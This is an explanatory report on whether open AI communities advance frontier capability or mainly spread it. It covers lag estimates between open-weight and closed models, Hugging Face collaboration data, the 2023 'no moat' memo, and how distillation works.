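# Whether open communities advance frontier AI capability or mainly spread it

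## What open communities are, and how to tell an advance from a copy

Open communities in artificial intelligence (AI) are the hobbyists, academics, non-profit institutes and small start-ups that work on AI models in public and share what they make. Few train a large model from scratch. Most start with a model that a company has released, then shrink it until it runs on a laptop, retrain it for a narrower job, combine it with other models or build software around it. Some observers believe this work advances what AI can do, perhaps faster than any single company could, while others believe it spreads what a few companies have already built. The answer matters for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and for who could build it first.

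### How developers make a large model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The function contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training means adjusting those numbers until the function does what its developers want.

Training begins with pretraining. The developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts every weight slightly to make the right token more likely. The Chinese company Alibaba put 18 trillion tokens through Qwen2.5-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). The result is a base model, which has a great deal of knowledge and skill but often fails to follow instructions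 because it only continues text. Pretraining is usually the most expensive part of building a model. In late 2025, the start-up Arcee AI bet much of its remaining cash on building a strong model of its own, and the pretraining run took 33 days, according to Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China*.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the base model further on example requests paired with good answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, by Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley (2023), estimates that fine-tuning data of the kind it used amounts to around a thousandth of pretraining data. The developer then uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and the developer adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The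 scores may come from people who compare two answers or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, owe much to this stage.

All of it uses compute, meaning chips running for days or months. Engineers measure compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. They test the finished model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which developers improve their scores on a benchmark until it saturates, people lose interest, and someone writes a harder one. They add that a developer can raise its score on a public benchmark simply by training on practice tasks that closely mimic it. A score is therefore some evidence of capability but not always good evidence, which matters when a small group announces that it has matched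 a big one.

### What an outsider can get hold of

OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, sell access to their best models through an API, a channel for sending requests to the company's machines. A customer can send any request at all but, as Gudibande and colleagues point out, cannot see the training data, the architecture or the probabilities behind each token. The customer gets text. (Training another model on that text is known as distillation.)

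Other companies let anyone download the weights, so a person with suitable hardware can run the model privately and fine-tune it. These companies seldom release the training data, and they now disclose less about it than they used to. *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* (Kaffee and Longpre, 2025) reports that in 2022 most downloaded models came with some meaningful information about their data, and that by 2025 fewer than 40 percent did.

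A few institutes release everything. In September 2026 IFM, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, published its K2 Horizon models with data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training) so that others could retrace and reproduce the work, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. The American non-profit Ai2 follows the same policy. Users can trace its *Olmo 3*, a model family from November 2025, back to its training data.

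| | From a closed company | From a company that releases weights | From an institute that releases everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to requests | Yes, for a fee | Yes | Yes |
| Weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | No | Seldom | Yes |
| Training code and checkpoints | No | Seldom in full | Yes |
| The compute behind it | No | No | No |

Only the bottom row separates AI from ordinary software. Open-source software flourished partly because anybody with a personal computer could turn published code into a working program at almost no cost. An essay from Air Street Press, the publishing arm of an investment firm, describes a hypothetical world in which this step cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In that world, a company could publish every line of its code and outsiders would still struggle to do much with it.

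### Closed labs, open-weight labs and communities

These differences in access divide the field into three groups. Closed labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their best models private. Open-weight labs, such as the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, also train large models at great expense but let anyone download the weights. Open communities work in public but do not train models near the frontier, the highest capability that any system has reached. Some groups are hard to place. Arcee is a small start-up that behaves like an open-weight lab. IFM is a research institute, but its largest K2 Horizon model has 375 billion parameters, and its work is part of a national push by the United Arab Emirates. A useful way to classify such groups is by whether they train large, competitive models themselves.

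Headlines about "open source catching up" nearly always concern the open-weight labs. In December 2026 the engineer Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how long each major downloadable model had trailed the first public closed model with the same score. The shortest lag was 64 days, for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Fable 5.1 from the closed lab Anthropic. *Introducing Olmicro*, from the same weeks, presents a community project by Ai2 consisting of five small base models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 built them so that researchers could study how language models learn on modest compute, not to catch up with Anthropic.

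News coverage can make it hard to tell open communities from companies that release open models. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese digest of Raschka's results, named Chinese companies in its headline, but its text took the figures as clear proof that "the open source community" was improving fast. The models Raschka discussed came from Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Amazon. Every open model in the comparison by Cloutier and colleagues, from Meta's Llama 2 in 2023 to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, is also a company's product. The causes people cite when the gap between open and closed models widens also concern companies. In late 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, these included tighter American rules on renting out advanced chips and stronger defences against distillation at the closed labs.

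The phrase "open source" probably causes much of the confusion, because it suggests a crowd of contributors. A programmer who finds a fault in an open-source program can send a correction for the maintainers to merge, but nobody can send Meta a few better layers for Llama. Air Street Press explains this by contrasting the cathedral, where a closed team builds in private, with the bazaar, where everyone works in the open. It argues that Meta rebuilt the cathedral and made entry free, and that for many users fine-tuning amounts to "the right to repaint the cathedral door".

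### The community in October 2023

The most detailed evidence of what outsiders do comes from the Hugging Face Hub, a website where anyone can upload, download and try out models. Osborne, Ding and Kirk (2024), in *The AI Community Building the Future?*, collected records of 348,181 models there in October 2023. They counted two developers as linked if both had contributed changes to the same model's repository, the online folder that holds its files. Of roughly 100,000 developers, 89% had no link to anyone.

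The other 10,524 had a median of two links each, while the best-connected developer had 3,140. Osborne and colleagues then gradually raised the number of links a developer needed to stay in the network, counting only links to others who remained. At 26 links, one group was left, in which every member had shared a repository with every other. Downloads were even more concentrated than collaboration. About 71% of the models had no downloads in the preceding month, and 1% of the models accounted for 99% of all downloads.

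The 89% figure can overstate how isolated developers were. Somebody who downloads Llama, fine-tunes it and uploads the result under a new name counts as isolated in this network, although the work rests entirely on someone else's. More than 1,000 volunteers from over 70 countries helped to build BLOOM, a multilingual model, but only 18 people contributed changes to its repository on the Hub. The figure is better read as showing that most developers worked alone on their own copy of something. Osborne and colleagues also caution that they saw only public repositories, on one platform, at one moment.

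Large organisations made many of the models people used. Among the 100 models that appeared most often in the Hub's demonstration apps, Meta made eight and Google seven. But in a ranking by how often models appeared alongside others in the same app, EleutherAI, a grassroots group that formed on a chat server, had 15 of the top 100 and Meta had 12. So non-commercial groups did make models that people built on, even if those weren't the strongest.

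Two years later, Kaffee and Longpre saw the balance on the platform moving towards hobbyists, independent researchers and small collectives. Many of these specialise in repackaging, adapting or quantizing models. Quantizing means storing the weights at lower precision so that a smaller machine can hold them. They argue that a single such release can sway which models people adopt as much as a major new base model can. This influence is real, but it is limited to who uses a model and how.

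### Three kinds of result, and a test

Much of the disagreement over open communities comes from using the word "innovation" for three different kinds of result. A capability advance means that a system does something no earlier system from any developer could do. A method advance is a technique that developers later use to make the strongest models better or cheaper to train. Diffusion means that more people get an existing capability, or get it more cheaply. Getting a language model to run on a phone is diffusion, however clever the engineering, if a larger machine could already do everything the phone now does.

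Being first is not quite enough for an advance, because somebody else may have been a week behind. The test is what would have existed without the contribution, and how much later. For any given level of ability, let F be the date when the first system anywhere reaches that level, and A the date when a particular group, such as people with a single gaming computer, can use a system at that level. Let F′ and A′ be the estimated dates in a world without the contribution. The size of the capability advance is F′ − F, and the size of the diffusion is A′ − A. A method advance also shows up in F′ − F, but later and in models that other people train. If both differences are zero, the contribution is a copy that made no practical difference.

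Suppose a closed lab releases a model in January that solves 80% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark. In March an open-weight lab publishes a model that solves 50%. Five doctoral students take the March model and devise a new rule for choosing which practice problems to use in reinforcement learning. In May they release a small version that runs on a gaming computer and solves 65%.

The students' result is not a capability advance, because the closed lab reached 80% in January and F does not change. Its effect on diffusion depends on when people with gaming computers would otherwise have had a model that scores 65%. If the open-weight lab releases a small model in July that scores 68%, and would have done so anyway, the students gave those people that capability two months earlier.

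The rule for choosing problems is harder to judge. Suppose the closed lab reports in November that it used the rule to train its new flagship and saved a fifth on reinforcement learning. This looks like a method advance if the lab would not have had the rule without the students. If a second university had independently published the same rule in August, the lab would have had it at most three months later anyway, and the students would get credit only for that head start. If the lab had been using the rule privately since the previous year, the students' work didn't advance the frontier. It gave the rest of the world, including open-weight labs, a technique that one company already had.

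That last complication is common. Closed labs publish little of what they know, and Raschka notes that they may have reached their published scores earlier with private models. The test therefore yields a range more often than a single number. It gives a community too much credit when a lab already had the idea in private, and too little when a lab adopts the community's idea without saying so. Independent rediscovery and documented adoption are about the best evidence available. One should also run the test on the company's release, because the students would have had nothing to improve in May without the March weights.

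### The memo that began the argument

The dispute took its present form on 4 May 2023, when the newsletter SemiAnalysis published a leaked Google document under the title *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023). To investors, a moat is an advantage that competitors cannot easily overcome. Patel and Ahmad got the document from an anonymous person on a public chat server. They verified that it was genuine and said they disagreed with it. A day later, Daniel (2023), in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory*, named the author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer who had circulated the text inside Google in early April.

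Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, because open source was "lapping" them both. His evidence was the rapid work on LLaMA, a language model that Meta launched on 24 February 2023 and that leaked to the public within about a week. By 12 March an enthusiast had it running, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. By 13 March people could fine-tune it in hours on a single consumer graphics card. On 19 March a team from several universities released Vicuna, a chatbot that cost $300 to train. Its makers rated it roughly equal to Google's Bard, though Sernau called their evaluation method suspect.

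LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, made this cheap. Fine-tuning normally changes every number in large tables of weights. LoRA instead expresses the change to each table as the product of two thin tables. For a square table 4,096 numbers on a side, a full update has about 16.8 million entries, while two thin tables of width 8 together have 65,536, or 256 times fewer. Sernau thought many small, quick improvements would overtake the giant models, because such updates cost about $100 and people could stack them, while companies must periodically retrain those models from scratch at great cost. He advised Google to publish the weights of some small models and to learn from outsiders.

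By the definitions above, most of Sernau's examples are diffusion. A Raspberry Pi running LLaMA does nothing that LLaMA could not already do, and a chatbot at parity with Bard is no better than Bard. One entry in his timeline says that a variant of LLaMA set a new record on ScienceQA, a benchmark of science questions, after an hour of training, but a record on a single test is weak evidence of an advance at the frontier. The case for advances in method is stronger, since Sernau said that Google was neglecting techniques that outsiders used every day. He also acknowledged that the outsiders were building on Meta's leaked model, and he called Meta the one clear winner because it had gained "an entire planet's worth of free labor."

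Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley, most of whom had also built Koala, a chatbot on Sernau's list, replied the same month. They fine-tuned open models to imitate ChatGPT and found that the models picked up its style. Human raters liked the answers, but tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving showed little or no gain. The group recommended building better base models, which is the step communities can least afford. They did not make the broader claim that communities only redistribute what labs make, though it is a short step from their findings, and their evidence covers only one technique in one year.

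Optimists are still making their case too. Zemlin (2025), who runs the Linux Foundation, wrote in *We Have No Moat* that the closed companies' head start had shrunk to 24 hours. His main example was OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. Hugging Face released a public imitation a day later, which he conceded was "not yet comparable". By his own account OpenAI moved first, so the example supports fast diffusion but doesn't show whether open communities make advances.

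Sernau's memo is about whether customers would pay, and it does not mention AGI, but what to expect about AGI depends on the same disagreement. If communities only spread capability, the first AGI will come from whichever company trains the strongest models, and volunteers will affect how many people can run and modify it afterwards. Method advances would bring AGI closer for everybody, and perhaps most for the closed labs, which can read every public paper and have the compute to use a good idea at full scale. A decentralized group could plausibly build AGI first only if communities produce capability advances of their own, and a government that watched only a handful of companies could then miss it.

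Who could have AGI some months after the first builder is a separate question, and so far the answer has depended mainly on companies. By Raschka's measure, the wait for the best open-weight model was about two months, and it ended when Moonshot chose to publish the weights. In 2023, the public got LLaMA's weights because somebody leaked them.

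## How far open models trail the best closed models

Raschka calculated a lag of 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of many published estimates. Others for 2026 run to ten months, and most of the difference comes from how people measure the lag and which tests they use.

### How to measure a lag

One way to measure the lag uses benchmarks scored from 0 to 100%, with a threshold at every 5 points. The lag for each threshold is the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first downloadable model crossing it. Averaging the lags over many thresholds and benchmarks gives a general figure.

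OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, and it crossed several thresholds that no earlier model had reached. DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 130 days (about 4.3 months) later, on 20 January 2025, and R1 crossed several of the same thresholds. Raschka, who compares models' overall scores on a fixed index instead of separate thresholds, also puts R1 130 days behind at release.

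The two methods do not always give the same lag. Suppose the best open model scores 20% on some test and a new one scores 40%, crossing the thresholds at 25, 30, 35 and 40% on the same day. Suppose also that closed models passed 40% four months earlier and 25% ten months earlier. Matching only the final score gives a lag of four months, while the threshold method also counts the longer lags at the lower thresholds. This is how Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, could produce a ten-month data point on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2 although the model itself was less than ten months behind.

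The lag grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December and 177 days behind two days later. Averaging only over release days therefore gives a shorter lag than averaging over every day.

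A lag can also be assigned to either of two dates. The 4.3 months could describe September 2024, when o1-preview opened the gap, or January 2025, when R1 closed it. The backward-looking measure uses the open model's date and shows how old the level is that open models have just reached. The forward-looking measure uses the closed model's date and shows how long open developers took to match what was then the best model. People who worry about the next closed model usually want the forward-looking measure, but nobody can calculate it yet for recent closed models that open models haven't matched. Leaving those models out would make recent lags look too short, since only the levels that open developers matched quickly would count.

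### Epoch AI's index, in months and in points

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. When the best closed and best open scores are plotted over time, the horizontal distance between the two lines shows how many months open models trail, and the vertical distance shows how many points.

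In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed the best closed models by 3.5 months over the period since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap in scores averaged 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The intervals are wide partly because the gap varied so much. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, scored level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

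Epoch AI found that between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed models by four months on average, and by 8 points on its index. For each day, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It tested significance by redrawing the benchmark scores at random many times and recalculating the index. An open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the redraws, which is a lenient rule. When Epoch required the open model's score to be higher outright, the average lag rose to six months.

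The two reports' estimates, three months and then four, are weak evidence that the gap widened. The earlier estimate's interval already includes four months, and that estimate is an average over levels of capability, while the later one is an average over days.

The 8-point gap and the four-month lag also look inconsistent. Epoch compares 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. At that pace, 8 points would take about eight months, twice the reported lag.

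Much of the mismatch comes from the lenient rule, which shortens the lag in months but doesn't change the gap in points. Under the strict rule, 8 points correspond to six months, which is much closer to the pace of the frontier. The rest probably comes from the frontier's uneven progress. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, OpenAI's best model was 6 points ahead. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to almost 8 points. The time lag grew by only three days, because it is counted from when closed models first passed 151.6, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had done by November 2025 at the latest. The frontier's average yearly gain would convert points into months only if the frontier rose at a constant speed.

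### Public and private benchmarks

A larger analysis from 2026 applied the threshold method to 17 benchmarks and produced about 110 data points. Nine of the benchmarks are public, so model developers can read the questions. The questions in the other eight are private, at least in principle. Open models trailed by four to six months on the public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the private ones.

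The most likely reason is that developers can train on tasks that closely mimic the test, which is why Cloutier and colleagues distrust public scores in general. Epoch suspects that open-weight labs do this more than closed labs, and lists it as a reason why its own four-month estimate may be too low. The 17-benchmark analysis suggests, while calling this speculation, that the lag is even longer in everyday work than on private tests. Its reasons are that closed labs have more business customers and so get more feedback from real use, and that both kinds of lab train most on tasks that a computer can check, which are also convenient to use as benchmarks.

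The gap may also be shorter than eight to ten months. Evaluators who keep their questions secret often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the data, and these hosts sometimes introduce faults that lower the scores. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, which could have raised closed models' scores. The first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky run, and evaluators usually test more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances to cross early by luck.

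Developers also reported many of the older scores themselves, and few benchmarks include every important model. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each supposed first model was plausibly the first, but the researchers overruled it in several cases, always to include more data. Because of these biases, the lag on private tests is a rough range, and the difference between public and private tests is the more reliable result.

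The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of test. WeirdML, one of the eight, is a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. In 2025 its makers reported in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* that, eleven months after o1-preview, no open model had caught up with the o1 generation on their tasks. By Raschka's index, however, R1 had matched o1-preview in 130 days.

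On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026), the testing company whose scores Raschka used, announced a new version of its Intelligence Index, the first to be based mostly on private datasets. If the pattern above holds, open models should look further behind on it than on the old version. Raschka avoided comparing across versions by using a separate index that the company keeps on a common scale.

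Specialised tests mostly give longer lags than Epoch's general estimate of four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models in October 2026 on a hacking-skills version of Epoch's index. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, matched the score closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, gives a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, though that test has only 60 photos.

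The British government's AI Security Institute, AISI, had found a slightly shorter lag in cyber capability that summer. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February on narrow tasks, and about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November on long attacks against simulated networks. The lag was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that defenders now have less time to prepare. A model half a year behind can still be dangerous. In another test on Epoch's list, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

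### Whether the gap is closing

The 17-benchmark analysis found that the gap was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) found the opposite after plotting every open model that had set a new open record on the Artificial Analysis index. The lag was widest for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, at 9.8 months, and smallest for DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026, at 2.2 months.

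Part of this disagreement comes from where the trend line starts. DeepSeek released V3, which was not a reasoning model, less than four weeks before R1. The gap was at a peak with V3 and a trough with R1, so it shrinks over time if the trend starts at V3 and grows if the trend starts at R1.

Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, showed how fragile such trend lines are. The gap on the headline index had been shrinking since mid-2024, and the line he fitted to it reached zero on 3 December 2026, a result he did not believe. When he did the same for each of 18 benchmarks, the average lag was almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind.

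Cloutier and colleagues think a single trend line misrepresents the gap, because each benchmark belongs to a period. They divide the history into early scaling, reasoning and agentic eras, the last being the one in which models carry out long tasks with tools. In their account, a closed lab finds something new at the start of each era and jumps ahead, then other labs work out what it did and catch up. In the reasoning era, an updated R1 matched o1-preview's score after 8.5 months. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

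The cycle is plausible and would explain why analysts who look at different years disagree. The evidence for the halving is weaker, because it rests on three eras and the authors chose when each one begins and which model opens it. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their own tests. If GPT-5.2 is taken as the opening model of the agentic era, GLM-5.2 took six months to catch up, and the catch-up time fell by less than a third.

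All of these figures measure the lag from a closed model's release, but labs have their models earlier. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, and they estimate a delay of about 114 days for the model behind Claude Fable 5. They argue that such delays are not new, so they don't explain the faster catch-up. But comparing who reaches a capability first requires including the full delay, which would roughly double the lag that Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

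### Models that non-profits and academics trained

Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have the highest scores among open models in Epoch's table for early 2026, so these averages describe open-weight labs and leave out open communities.

Scores are scarce for models trained by non-profits, universities or volunteers. Epoch lists Vicuna, the university chatbot from 2023, without an index score. Artificial Analysis lists Ai2's OLMo 2 7B and IFM's K2-V2 but appears to give neither an intelligence score. One older comparison is possible with Falcon-40B, which a research institute in the United Arab Emirates released in May 2023. It scores about 104 on Epoch's index, 22 points below GPT-4. Meta's Llama 2 70B, released that July, was 13 points below GPT-4.

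Ai2's Olmo 3 was at least seven months behind the best closed models when it came out on 20 November 2025. That minimum generously assumes it was as strong as Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released two weeks earlier and which scores 145.6. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level by 16 April. The true gap is probably a year or more, because Epoch found in 2025 that even the best models small enough for a consumer graphics card took up to a year to match the frontier, and Ai2, a non-profit, would have had to equal the best company models of that size to do as well.

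The same reasoning gives a minimum lag for IFM's K2 Horizon, which CNA reports was meant to show that an open model can perform competitively. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it was released, so if K2 Horizon, which came out later, was no stronger, it was more than three months behind in September 2026.

Ai2 does not seem to be pursuing these scores. It presented two more language-model projects, Olmo Hybrid and Bolmo, at a research conference in October 2026. On 30 November it announced the release of training tools, research agents, multimodal models and the small Olmicro models. If none of its 2026 models is stronger than Olmo 3, its lag was more than nineteen months by December, because the lag grows by a month for each month without a stronger model.

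Community groups get much closer to the frontier when they start from a company's weights. Hermes 2 Theta, which the start-ups Nous Research and Arcee AI released in June 2024, is a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3 70B. How far such a model trails the best closed one depends mostly on Meta's pretraining, and the community contributes what the fine-tuning adds.

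## Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs

Hermes 2 Theta builds on a company's weights. Outsiders can also build on a company's outputs through distillation, which means training their own model (the student) on what a stronger model (the teacher) produces. Distillation works even when the teacher's weights are private, which makes it the most direct way for outsiders to copy what a closed lab has built. The student can learn to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, or it can train on the text the teacher writes.

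### Matching the teacher's probabilities

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), written at Google, gave distillation its name and standard formula. The paper starts with classifiers, models that sort inputs into fixed categories. A classifier shown a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. Both answers are wrong, but the ratio of their probabilities contains information about which things resemble each other. A student model trained only on the label "BMW" doesn't get that information.

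A network first gives each category i a raw score zᵢ, called a logit. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising it flattens the probabilities. Suppose the teacher's logits are 8 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. At T = 1 the probabilities are 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%, so a student that matches them learns little beyond "BMW". At T = 4 they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, so the resemblance between cars and trucks noticeably affects training.

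Training makes a number called the loss as small as possible. When the correct answers are known, the student's loss has two parts:

L = α · T² · H(p(T), q(T)) + (1 − α) · H(y, q(1))

Here p(T) and q(T) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T, y is the correct answer, and α sets the balance between the two parts. H is the cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the targets. The factor T² is needed because the teacher's part produces gradients about T² times smaller at temperature T. Without it, the teacher's influence at T = 4 would be about 16 times too weak. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with most of the weight on the teacher's part. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

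"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested distillation on images of handwritten digits. A large network, the teacher, made 67 errors on the test, and a smaller one, the student, made 146. Training the student to match the teacher's output probabilities at a temperature of 20 cut its errors to 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images, and the student answered "3" too rarely. They corrected this by adjusting its bias for that digit, which they tuned on the test set itself. The student then recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, having learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

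### Training on the teacher's text

A language model is a classifier whose categories are tokens, so the same loss works at every position in a text. But the loss requires the teacher's probabilities, and a closed lab's API hides them. Outsiders can still send the teacher thousands of questions, save the answers and fine-tune a student on them as if people had written them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether developers with little compute can compete, notes that this isn't distillation in the original sense, although most people now call it that.

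Text holds less information per token than the teacher's full probabilities, because it shows which token the teacher picked but not how close the alternatives came. Asking the same question many times recovers some of this, since a word that begins 70 out of 100 answers likely had a probability of about 70%. But long answers soon diverge, so at most positions the student has only one example of the teacher's choice.

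Small academic groups can afford the method. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with a cheaper OpenAI model and assembling 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Reuters found the project in a review of Chinese documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*.

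Anyone who runs an open-weight teacher can read its token probabilities. But matching them is awkward when the student model splits text into different tokens, so training on the teacher's text is often the practical choice even when its weights are open.

### Grading the student's own attempts

A student trained on good text has to continue its own text when people use it, and one early mistake can lead it into a passage unlike anything in its training, where it is more likely to make another. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by letting the student write the training text. The student answers a question, the teacher computes the probabilities it would have given to every token at each position in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If the student writes "17 × 6 = 112", the teacher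 will have put most of its probability on 102, so the student gets a correction at the point of the error.

Distance here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P / Q), which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Both kinds of training minimise the average of D(teacher‖student) over all positions in a text. Ordinary distillation uses a fixed collection of texts, while on-policy distillation uses new texts that the student produces throughout training.

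The direction of the divergence also matters. D(teacher‖student) penalises the student for giving too little probability to outputs the teacher gives high probability, so a small student spreads its probability too widely and sometimes writes things the teacher never would. D(student‖teacher) penalises the student for writing things the teacher gives low probability, which tends to produce better but less varied answers. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best choice depended on the task.

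The teacher in the on-policy distillation experiments had about 3 billion weights and the students had between 77 million and 800 million, which is very small by current standards. Averaged over the student sizes, the on-policy method improved the students 2.1 times as much as older forms of distillation on summarising news, 1.9 times as much on arithmetic and 1.7 times as much on translation. The method also needs the teacher's probabilities on text that the student wrote, so in this form an outsider can use it only with an open-weight teacher, which trails the closed labs' models by several months.

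### What survives when the student is smaller

The clearest measurements come from DeepSeek. Its R1 model has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for any one token, so it needs far more hardware than most people own. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes six smaller students built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models. DeepSeek trained them on about 805,000 examples averaging nearly 5,400 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. Roughly 600,000 of the examples were reasoning problems. For these, DeepSeek sampled several answers to each question and kept only the correct ones, with their full working. The students trained on the text alone.

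| Model | Weights | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 671 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student on Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student on Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student on Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student on Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | not public | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

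AIME is an exam for strong high-school mathematicians, and MATH-500 is a set of mostly easier competition problems. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

The 1.5-billion-weight student, small enough for a laptop, beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests. This spread a lot of capability but did not advance it, because OpenAI's o1 had already scored 79.2% on AIME and 96.4% on MATH-500. DeepSeek made these students itself, but communities soon did similar work. Open-R1, a public effort to reproduce R1, published its own distilled datasets.

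The smallest student scores 13 points lower than R1 on MATH and 38 points lower on GPQA. Random guessing would get 25% on GPQA, which has four options per question, so the student keeps only about a fifth of R1's margin over guessing.

The most likely reason is that GPQA depends more on stored knowledge. A model can solve many MATH problems with a modest stock of rules, and the teacher's text shows how to apply them. A chemistry question may depend on one fact, and a model that lacks it usually can't work it out by reasoning. Smaller models store fewer facts, and DeepSeek's training set added few, since 49% of its examples were mathematics, 26% were code and 1.3% were science. The largest of the six students, built on a 70-billion-weight Llama, had the highest GPQA score, 65.2%, although the 32-billion-weight Qwen student beat it on AIME. This would make sense if extra weights mainly help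 a model store knowledge.

MATH is also easy for these models, so their scores bunch near the top and a real loss of skill lowers them by only a few points. On AIME, a much harder mathematics test, the smallest student scored 51 points below R1. Smaller models therefore lose some of the teacher's reasoning ability too, and they retain it best on problems well within the teacher's ability.

The choice of starting models probably explains only a little of the contrast. DeepSeek built its two smallest students on versions of Qwen that already specialised in mathematics, but a student built on a general-purpose Llama with 8 billion weights did nearly as well. It scored 89.1% on MATH, against 92.8% for the 7-billion-weight Qwen student, and the two were level on GPQA. DeepSeek didn't test any of these causes separately.

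Guo and colleagues tested whether a small model needed a teacher at all by training Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps, on problems in mathematics, code and science. It reached 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA, while the distilled model of the same size reached 72.6% and 62.1%. A small model can therefore learn from a stronger model's text what it would struggle to discover through reinforcement learning, even with far more compute. They concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond existing abilities may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Both requirements favour developers with the most compute.

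### The 2023 study that called imitation a false promise

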